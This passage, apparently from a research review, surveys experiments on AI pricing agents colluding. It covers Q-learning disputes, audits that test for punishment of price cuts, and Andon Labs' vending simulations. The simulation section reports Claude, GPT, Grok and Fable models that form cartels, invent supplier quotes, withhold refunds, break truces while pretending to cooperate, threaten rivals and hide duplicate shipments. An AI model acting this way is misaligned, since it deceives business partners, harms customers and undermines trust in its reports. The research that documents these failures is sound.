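The 10 per cent increase when the sellers are unequally patient may be mostly price leadership, which requires no threat to punish price cuts. Suppose the impatient seller always charges the price that maximises its current profit. By the demand formula, the patient seller then does best by charging about 1.63, because its rival will respond by charging about 1.54. Their average price is nearly 8 per cent above the competitive level.

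For unequal information, Keppo and colleagues extend the standard calculation of how patient a seller must be. Let *g* be what a seller gains in one period by cutting its price, and *L* what it loses in each later period if its rival returns to the competitive price. If the rival detects the cut with probability ρ, the seller holds the high price when

$$\delta \ge \frac{g}{g+\rho L}$$

At a shared price of 1.80, *g* is about 0.037 and *L* is about 0.104. The seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.26 if its rival detects every price cut, 0.42 if it detects half of them and 0.78 if it detects one in ten. An agent therefore has more reason to cheat when its rival cannot see its prices.

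With a discount factor of 0.95, however, a seller should hold its price unless its rival is almost certain not to notice a cut. The agent without price data could still see its own sales fall, so the theory doesn't readily explain why prices fell as far as they did. Keppo and colleagues use the theory only to predict the direction of the effect.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These percentages all use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. Recalculating the competitive price for each market from the demand formula, with its other values unchanged, gives different percentages.

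| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Reported increase | Increase over the market's own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| Three | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

With three agents, prices reached the monopoly level on average. The index was much lower with four or five agents, as theory suggests, but prices were further above the competitive level than the reported percentages imply. The five-agent markets had not settled after 1,000 periods, and the price in the table is the lowest any agent was charging at the end.

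Results vary between models even with four sellers. Claude's average price in Lee's market corresponds to a price index of 0.80, almost twice that of the DeepSeek-R1 agents. The instructions and the length of the recorded history also differed, so the choice of model may not explain the whole gap.

### When sellers use different models

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, whereas Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. One reason for the difference is that Keppo and colleagues gave agents unequal patience, which changes their goals, and unequal data, which changes what they can observe. Lee's agents had the same goal and information and differed only in their model.

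In their closest comparison, Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. Both agents were patient, and prices still settled 21 per cent above the competitive level, but took more than twice as long to get there. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. In a market where firms choose quantities, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarises, also found broadly similar collusion between models from different companies and between copies of the same model.

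Competition from a different kind of program can disrupt collusion more. When Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a Q-learner, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. At the end, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8 per cent if it was still learning.

The comparison also depends on the measure, because Keppo and colleagues report prices while Lee relies mainly on profits. The table below compares each of Lee's mixed markets with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it.

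| Models in the market | Price | Average price in same-model markets | Profit index | Average profit index in same-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 nano | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT-5 nano | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
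| GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Average prices were lower in all seven mixed markets, though only by 2 cents when Gemini and Claude shared the market. Profits still rose in that market because fewer runs got stuck at prices so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits. This happened in four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone and in one with Claude present.

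These averages suggest that customers would pay more if two of four DeepSeek sellers switched to Gemini, with the price rising from 1.51 to 1.82, and less if two of four Gemini sellers switched to DeepSeek, with the price falling from 2.29 to 1.82.

The evidence for individual combinations of models is limited. After correction for testing seven mixed markets, only the fall in profit in the four-model market remains statistically significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests. The evidence that GPT-5 nano destabilises markets is much stronger. Only 11 of 100 runs with it settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

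### The leader earns less

In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Because of this six-cent difference, each DeepSeek seller earned more profit than each Gemini seller, by about a quarter of the monopoly rent (the extra profit a firm earns at the monopoly price compared with the competitive price).

In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5 nano. Gemini, which generally led price increases, earned the least of the three models that colluded. When all four models competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek (profit indices of 0.16 and 0.12), although Lee describes the order as the same as in the two-model markets.

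Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when sellers used the same model with different instructions. The agent with the profitability wording charged more but earned less than the agent with the undercutting wording. Price leadership explains both results. The leader keeps the general price level high, and a follower can charge slightly less and sell more. This can continue only if the leader tolerates it, as Lee's Gemini agents usually did once prices had settled. A leader that punished every undercut would reduce the follower's advantage but risk ending the high prices that benefit both.

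### What the agent can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Most of their experiments used Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, which closely followed the standard experiment, the agent chose a price each period after reading a raw record that included the rival's prices.

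Another version received a summary of how each of its own prices had performed, but not the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and the software drew prices from this distribution until the next update. This version is cheaper to run because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

The researchers tested both versions in a market where the cheapest seller serves every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, customers will pay up to 0.36, and the competitive price is between 0.10 and about 0.13. Customers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the raw record, and 95 per cent when both used summaries and distributions.

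Bichler and colleagues altered the agent step by step in the standard experiment's two-seller market to find out which change mattered. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent chose a distribution instead of one price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index. Combining all the changes, with updates every 50 periods, reduced the index to 0.13. These figures are approximate because each version was run only five times and the results varied widely.

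The agents' notes changed in the same way. With a raw record and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with summaries and hidden prices. The result also fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one seller can no longer see its rival's prices. Q-learners may depend less on information about rivals, since hiding rivals' output lowered their profits only slightly in Calzolari and colleagues' quantity-setting market.

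Prices can rise above the competitive range even when one agent cannot see the other's prices. In one run, an agent saw only its own results, while its rival had the raw record and repeatedly returned to a high price. The first agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and raised its prices too. Customers paid an average of about 0.26, twice the top of the competitive range. When the first agent could see its rival's prices, the average was 0.36 in the last 100 periods. Each figure comes from a single run.

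### A comparison with ordinary learning programs

Bichler and colleagues also ran seven other learning programs in the market where the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales. They tested all 28 pairings for ten million periods each. Twenty-five pairings ended in the competitive range, including 20 of the 21 without UCB, a program that favours prices it has tried less often. Two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices near the maximum. Q-learning was not among the seven, so the result does not contradict the experiments in which Q-learners collude.

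The comparison suggests that aiming for long-term profit is not enough to produce high prices. PPO, a deep reinforcement learning method that aims for high cumulative profit, ended in the competitive range in five of its seven pairings. In the same market, LLM agents with the raw record kept prices high within 300 periods.

A firm may have a reason to adopt an LLM agent even if its rivals don't. The version with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of total profit against each of four ordinary learners over 2,000 periods, mainly by competing faster and undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The version with the raw record lost to one program that used the rival's visible price to calculate what every alternative would have earned. That program stayed slightly below the LLM agent's price and took 71 per cent of the profit.

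Against a very simple rival, the LLM agent raised prices without mutual understanding. The rival raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after failing to sell. From the third period, the agent matched the rival's price. Because equal prices split the customers, the rival always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both prices reached the maximum in period 21 and stayed there.

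### Dividing products between firms

Firms can also restrain competition by leaving each other's markets. In an experiment that Lee summarises, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents choose how much of two products to sell. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply.

Whether this restrains competition depends on how large the cost difference is. Suppose the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and each firm can make its own speciality for free. If making the other product costs the firm 6 per unit, competition alone leads each firm to sell 6 units of its speciality and none of the other product.

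If the other product costs only 2 per unit, competing firms each sell about 4.67 units of their speciality and 2.67 of the other, and both products sell for 4.67. If the firms instead divide the products between them, the price rises to 6 and each firm's profit rises from 28.9 to 36. Either firm could then earn another 4 by selling two units of its rival's product, so the division would last only if the threat of retaliation deterred them or they failed to notice the opportunity.

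## Do high prices prove that agents are colluding?

High prices, like a division of products, can last because firms fear retaliation or because they have missed an opportunity. The argument that high prices prove collusion has four steps:

1. Prices are above the competitive price.
2. At these prices, a firm could earn more this period by charging less than its rivals.
3. An agent that maximises profit would take this gain unless it stood to lose more later.
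4. The later loss can only come from rivals that punish the cut.

Researchers can calculate the first two steps once they know demand and costs. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues introduced, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92 earns 0.34 by charging the same price and 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66. The rest of the argument assumes that the agent has discovered this gain and that it keeps its price high because its rivals would retaliate against a cut, but either assumption can be false.

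### High prices without a threat

An agent can miss the gain because it follows a fixed rule. Suppose every firm charges its cost plus 0.50, whatever the others do. With two sellers, this gives a price index of 0.06, which looks competitive. With four sellers, the competitive price is lower, and the index rises to 0.23 although the firms' conduct is the same.

Language models also copy numbers from their prompts. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, without giving any reason to charge that price. The model almost never charged 1.34 without the line, but with it, the model opened at exactly 1.34 in 51 per cent of cases. Of 19 versions they had trained to set prices, 16 opened at 1.34 at least 97 per cent of the time. When the line gave one of these versions a price of 1.70 instead, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices,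 its median price was 1.69. A merchant who mentions an old list price in a prompt could keep prices up in the same way.

Sellers that misjudge demand can reach the monopoly price without taking each other into account. If one of the two sellers raises its price by 10 cents from the competitive level, it loses 21 per cent of its sales, but if both do so together, each loses less than 3 per cent. If both always change their prices at the same time, perhaps because they share a supplier, and each estimates demand from only its own prices and sales, each will conclude that customers hardly react to price. If both then keep raising their prices for as long as they estimate that doing so is profitable, they will stop exactly at the monopoly price, because their estimates describe what happens when both prices move together. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*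 (2026) studies sellers that make this general kind of mistake, fitting a wrong model of demand and then optimising as if it were right.

An agent may also keep its price high because of a threat that no longer exists. If it trained against rivals that punished every price cut, it can keep avoiding cuts in a market where nobody would respond to them. Its prices would look like a cartel member's, but a rival could undercut it and keep the gain.

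### The dispute over Q-learning

A learning program can miss a more profitable price because it has not tried that price at the right time. Several critics think this explains the high prices of Q-learners better than punishment does. According to *Learning to Charge More*, Abada and Lambin attribute these prices to imperfect exploration rather than to the programs' sophistication. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who also raised the objection about time in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed how Q-learning works. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, they found no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners with enough random exploration do not collude in a Bertrand market.

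*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how high prices can arise between programs that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish anyone. The invented market used earlier to explain Q-learning can illustrate this. Each seller earns 10 when both charge the high price and 5 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 13 and its rival earns 1. Without memory, each program's table has two cells, one for each price. In this example, both cells start at 14, which is too optimistic, the learning rate is 0.5, and future profit has no weight.

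1. Both sellers try the high price and earn 10. Its estimate falls to 12.
2. The low price now has the higher estimate. Both try it and earn 5, and its estimate falls to 9.5.
3. Both return to the high price. Its estimate sinks towards 10 but never reaches 9.5, so they stay there.

Either seller could earn 13 by charging the low price while the other charges the high one. Neither table reflects this, because each seller has charged the low price only when the other did too. In this example, one random trial of the low price is enough to end the high prices. The seller that tries it earns 13 while its rival earns 1, and after about a dozen periods both charge the low price for good.

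In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, high prices survive a limited amount of random exploration. The programs have mostly charged the high price together, so their estimates for it stay high during a spell of competition, and both eventually return to it. This "spontaneous coupling" disappears if the programs update the estimates for both prices every period, because the estimate for the high price then falls while the rival charges the low one. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier research found important for such outcomes, all of which the example meets: little exploration, updating only the chosen price, and how often the sellers choose the same price.

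In a 2023 reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if punishment keeps prices high, and spurious if prices are high only because the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They simulated two sellers of identical goods, with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Programs without memory settled on prices well above cost if they started with over-optimistic estimates and did not explore at random. Those that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost.

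The researchers then let the programs remember the last period's prices. Programs that explored at random priced competitively when their discount factor was low, and earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit when it was high enough. Programs with over-optimistic starting estimates kept prices high even with a discount factor close to zero, when future punishment could not affect their choices. When the researchers forced price cuts, the patient programs that had explored at random punished them, but the impatient optimistic ones did not.

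The two sides are therefore partly describing different programs, and an observer cannot tell from the price alone which kind is in the market. Calvano and colleagues accept that updating every estimate at once makes spurious collusion less likely, but note that a program needs extra information about the market to do this. Their reply does not explain why enough random exploration would remove collusion altogether. Exploration that never fades may keep interrupting any punishment scheme, whereas in their simulations exploration dies away.

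Epivent and Lambin raised a different doubt by pointing out that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu confirmed this in a test where Q-learners lowered their price by 1.27 times the size of a rival's cut and by 1.26 times the size of a rival's increase. A seller that wanted only to deter undercutting would have no reason to punish an increase. Calvano and colleagues answer that this is still genuine collusion, because some textbook strategies also punish increases, but they call the behaviour puzzling. The rival did lose money by cutting its price, so the response could deter cuts. But the Q-learners seem to react to any departure from familiar prices, not just to cheating.

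### Copying a market and forcing a cut

Tran and Yu designed an audit to test directly for enforcement. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes. In the copy, they lower one agent's price for a single period, then let both versions continue with the same random draws. The response is the difference between the rival's next prices in the two versions, divided by the size of the cut, so a rival that matches the cut in full has a response of 1.

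Tran and Yu diagnose punishment only if the response is significantly larger than the 0.29 to 0.44 that current profit alone explains and the price cut is not profitable. They calculate profitability by adding up the agent's discounted profits over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods.

The pairing is less exact for models that run on OpenAI's servers. Without any forced cut, the two versions gave identical answers in 23 to 45 per cent of calls, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for models on the researchers' own machines. This makes the results noisier but does not bias them.

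The audit also includes placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, for instance because they are instructed to count only the current period's profit. If a placebo produces the same evidence as the agent being tested, that evidence cannot show collusion. The placebos exposed a weakness in a measure that Fish and colleagues had used, the statistical link between an agent's price and its rival's previous price. In the same set-up, a placebo version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed a link twice as strong as GPT-4's.

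Another check is to change the unit of currency. If every price, cost and customer valuation is ten times as large, the competitive price, the monopoly price and any collusive equilibrium price also rise tenfold, so the price index should stay the same. If the index moves, the agent is following a rule about numbers. Tran and Yu tried this on seven set-ups of open models that had instructions but no extra training, and the index moved in six. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it fell from 0.85, which looks close to monopoly, to −0.09.

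Finally, the researchers tested agents known to punish price cuts, to check that the audit could detect them. Q-learners responded to a cut by 1.3 times its size. Qwen3-8B, instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price, responded by 1.72 times. Cutting the price lost money in both cases.

### What training teaches a pricing agent

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B as a pricing agent. Before training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, earned about an eighth of the competitive profit and ignored its rival. They trained it against three kinds of rival and then paired each resulting agent with a copy of itself.

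When the agent played against a copy of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive mark-up of 0.47. All but 2 of 8,000 prices had this mark-up. When the currency changed, the agent kept its mark-up at 0.50 although the competitive mark-up had risen to 4.73, so it had learned a fixed mark-up that happened to be close to the competitive one in the original currency.

The next rival played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. A price cut against this rival wins customers for one period and then lowers both prices, so the agent learned to keep its price high to avoid this punishment. When paired with a copy of itself, it charged exactly twice its cost. But training had not taught the agent to punish price cuts, so when either copy cut its price by 10 per cent, the other did not respond and the cut was profitable.

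The last rival was a cheater that, from the third period, undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. Only a costly price war, with a price well below the competitive level, would stop it for ten periods. The agent never learned to wage this war. It learned to match the cheater's last price, which was profitable because the cheater went back to the monopoly price anyway. When the agent played against a copy of itself, this matching punished undercutting.

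| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on profit | Runs that enforced high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 | none |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 | 4 of 9 |

Every column except the last describes the first training run against each rival. The effect on profit is given as a multiple of one period's competitive profit. The self-play agent's price was already near the competitive level, so its price cut lost money even without any response.

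The agents trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater had the same profit index, and both charged twice their cost in nearly every period. Estimating their responses statistically would not reveal a difference either, because their prices hardly ever change. The researchers distinguished them by putting one of each in the same market and forcing price cuts. The agent trained against the cheater matched its rival's cut, and the rival lost 0.49 of a period's competitive profit. The agent trained against tit-for-tat ignored its rival's cut, and the rival gained 0.40.

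Enforcement was weak even in the four runs that had it, and two of those only narrowly passed the test. In three other runs, prices also stayed high, but a 10 per cent price cut was profitable. In the last two, the copies drove prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the true share of runs with enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

Matching a price cut is a poor deterrent. A 10 per cent cut from a price of twice the cost gains a firm 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and a rival that copies the cut in the next period reduces the firm's profit in that period by 0.434. The cut therefore loses money only if the discount factor is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91. In the first run, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money.

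Matching the rival's last price was easy to learn because that price appears in the prompt. The price needed to start a price war does not, and each run tried such a price only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a rival's cheating. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten and rewarded it like any other choice, all four runs learned it, but in three of them the copies mostly used it only in situations similar to the forced ones. Q-learners, which try every price, learned price wars in 49 of 50 runs, though they had thirty times as much experience. The language models' failure to discover price wars is therefore weak evidence about what longer or more varied training would produce.

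### One prompted model in nine

Firms can also give a language model instructions without training it further. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing market, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. With Fish and colleagues' instructions and a high level of reasoning, its response to a 10 per cent cut was 1.01, whereas the response of a rival maximising only current profit would have been 0.37. Qwen3-32B also followed some cuts by more than current profit would justify, but so did its placebo, so this does not count as punishment in the audit.

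However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight runs settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Punishment and high prices can therefore each occur without the other.

The researchers also restored one of the two cartel-like runs with the same prices, history and written plans, but told the model that only current profit counted. Its response fell to 0.40, about what current profit alone would explain. It is less clear that GPT-5.2's response made price cuts unprofitable. A cut lost an average of 0.49 of a period's competitive profit, but the margin of error was 0.62, so the diagnosis depends on the size of the response. An agent's written comments about its rivals are not enough to show whether it is colluding.

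### What the audit can miss

The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every pricing market had two sellers and simple, fixed demand. GPT-5.2 was the only leading commercial model in the pricing tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about larger models after long training, or about agents with tools and longer memories.

The forced cut lasts only one period. An agent that punishes only large or lasting cuts could pass the test, and so could the no-regret learners described earlier. The auditor must also be able to copy the market. For an agent already in use, the auditor would have to build a replica or compare price cuts across similar real markets, with less precise results. Tran and Yu warn against reading their findings as evidence that deployed systems are safe.

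Agents may collude in a replica but not in the real market, or the reverse. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes research in which RL programs stopped colluding when they moved from the training environment to the market. Tran and Yu also found a risk of the reverse, because their cheater-trained agents enforced high prices only after they met copies of themselves.

### Why the difference matters for remedies

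When sellers charge twice their cost, a competitor that undercuts them soon loses its advantage if they match the cut, but if they ignore it, the competitor keeps the extra profit and has a reason to continue. Hiding rivals' prices would make matching harder, but it would not change the prices of agents that charge twice their cost out of habit.

A firm that has misread demand needs to vary its price independently of its rival's. It would then find that it loses 21 per cent of its sales when it raises its price by 10 cents, instead of 3 per cent. If a number in the prompt is causing the high prices, removing it may be enough. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) raises the further concern that firms with similar models or shared data may set similar prices without any punishment. More varied models and data would address this directly, but might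 not stop different models from punishing one another.

More random exploration can lower the prices that Q-learners set, but it can also lead them to collude. Prices fall when the programs have no memory or give little weight to future profits, because they learn that undercutting is profitable. In *Algorithmic collusion*, however, programs that had a memory and gave more weight to future profits learned to punish price cuts under the same kind of exploration. An authority that ordered more exploration because prices were high could therefore cause collusion where there had been none.

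The distinction is less sharp for language models, because changing the prompt can correct a habit but can also stop punishment. This happened when GPT-5.2's instructions no longer told it to count future profit.

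## Do agents that run a whole business lie and form cartels?

Agents in the pricing experiments could only choose a price or a quantity, which gave them little chance to lie. An agent that runs a whole business also bargains with suppliers, answers complaints and can write to its rivals. Andon Labs' vending simulation includes all of these tasks, and the company used it to test a series of new models during 2026.

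### The vending machine test

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with 500 dollars and one vending machine in San Francisco and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, orders from them by email and moves the deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The location costs 2 dollars a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs.

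Some suppliers try to exploit the agent with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, and the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, and trusted suppliers can go out of business. Customers demand refunds, and each refund reduces the agent's score, which is its bank balance at the end of the year.

In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that customers there almost always pick the cheapest option. The market is therefore close to Bertrand competition with identical goods. If three machines each sell 10 cans a day at 2.15 dollars, and a can costs 1 dollar, each machine earns 11.50 dollars a day. If one cuts its price to 2.14 dollars and takes all 30 sales, it earns 34.20 dollars.

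The wording of the agents' instructions varied. The version on Andon Labs' page for the benchmark makes profit and the bank balance the agent's primary goal and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were told more bluntly to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) summarises the July mission as making more money than the other models. Andon Labs summarises the September goal as making as much money as possible in the year. Differences between models tested months apart may therefore partly reflect different instructions.

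### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Opus 4.6 withheld other refunds besides the one for the Snickers bar. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had bought from competitors. It placed only one more order with that supplier. When the supplier cut its prices by 40 per cent, the model replied that other distributors were still quoting far less, such as 0.50 to 0.80 dollars for chips. Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, the model had invented these quotes.

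In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price cartel. According to Futurism, it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and deceptively denied doing so several simulated months later. It bargained hard too, selling chocolate bars at a large mark-up to rivals desperate for stock.

Opus 4.7 behaved similarly. Andon Labs found that the model invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5, which had the same instruction, cited real prices and refunded every customer, but it joined some cartels.

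In Andon Labs' tests in May, Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and the company found none of their deceptive conduct. In one run, though, it agreed to coordinate with rivals, raised its main drinks prices by about 34 per cent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened price wars. It warned one rival that it and another agent had far deeper reserves, and asked the rival to restore its earlier prices. Such a threat goes further than a bare agreement, but it becomes enforcement only if the agent acts on it.

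Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors, but most of its failures had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of its Coke well above rivals' prices even after sales had stopped.

Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned for too long, which repeatedly filled its working memory and forced it to compress its records. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Bargaining is the only weakness that Opus 4.8's honesty might help explain. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the quotes Opus 4.7 invented may have helped.

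Lying reappeared in June with Claude Fable 5. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more runs in its other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten, so the evidence for a difference is moderate. Part of the gap may arise because Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for email volume, Fable 5's rate of emails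 about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out fixing prices as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization".

The model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model refuses acts based on how easily others could detect them, not how much harm they would do. Opus 4.8's notes fit this idea. When it turned down collusion, it usually cited the risk of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. But training may have covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing. An experiment that varied the chance of detection while keeping the act the same would distinguish between the two explanations.

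### Broken truces in July

In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents wrote to one another under human names. Each knew the others were AI systems but not which models, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

The agents began coordinating prices once they learned that their vending machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and soon sold at $2.14, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

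Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes Opus 5 as pretending to cooperate while secretly lowering its prices. The promise to cooperate deceived its rivals if Opus 5 already intended to cut prices when it agreed. Deciding to cut them later would be an ordinary deviation from a cartel.

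The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, because customers gain when a seller breaks a promise to keep prices high. A model that never broke a truce could have avoided cartels, or it could have joined one and kept every promise. The six games with cartels are therefore more worrying for customers than the 11 betrayals, which are mainly evidence about whether others can trust the model.

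Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed that the sellers divide products between them or set minimum prices. The agents could report misconduct to a simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. TechRepublic compares this to companies whose procedures for raising problems never change anything.

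According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about 7,400 dollars, Opus 5 second with about 7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about 3,200. The winner was not the model that broke the most truces. Several trade reports give 11,182 dollars as Opus 5's winning balance in the Arena, but that figure is its average when it ran a machine alone.

TechFeed also notes that only days earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may deceive rarely across a broad set of tests but often in one where lying is profitable and nobody objects. A business that plans to use the model for purchasing should give more weight to that one test.

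### No cartels in September, but more lies

*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports six solo runs of each model, followed by four Arena games with all three together.

None of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. A random shuffle of the ten games would have a 1 in 210 chance of assigning all six cartel games to Opus 5. But the rivals had also changed, and a cartel needs a willing partner, so Opus 5.5's repeated refusals are better evidence that the model itself had changed.

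All three still lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could read as it wrote) or if its reasoning shows that it made up the figure deliberately.

The most elaborate case came from Opus 5.5. On day 200 of one run, it wrote to a new supplier with a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged "for months". It had bought from that distributor for only about three weeks, and every price on the list was 78% to 80% of the real one. It listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95, for example, when it had paid about $1.20. The errors all favoured the agent by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that it calculated them. Faulty memory would have made some prices too high and others too low, by varying amounts.

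In another run, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier but didn't get. The competing supplier matched the invented price.

Grok 4.7 exaggerated less. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45. GPT-6 Sol made a false claim about a current supplier's quote, the first time Andon Labs had seen an OpenAI model lie to a supplier in this test.

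Some of the other conduct is harder to classify. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Keeping quiet about a supplier's mistake does not meet the definition of deception used here, because the agent did nothing to create the false belief, though keeping the goods may be wrong for other reasons. GPT-6 Sol also sold stock it had promised to withdraw, which is a clearer case of deception because the agent itself made the promise. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which is stronger evidence of a pattern than a single unreported delivery because the policy guides the agent's later conduct.

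Lying to suppliers and fixing prices with rivals appear to be separate tendencies. Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but Andon Labs found no evidence that it lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but did not fix prices. GPT-5.5 joined some cartels but cited real prices and paid its refunds. A developer that trains a model not to collude therefore cannot assume that the model will also stop lying. Some of these models would have passed a test for only one kind of misconduct.

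### Does deception pay?

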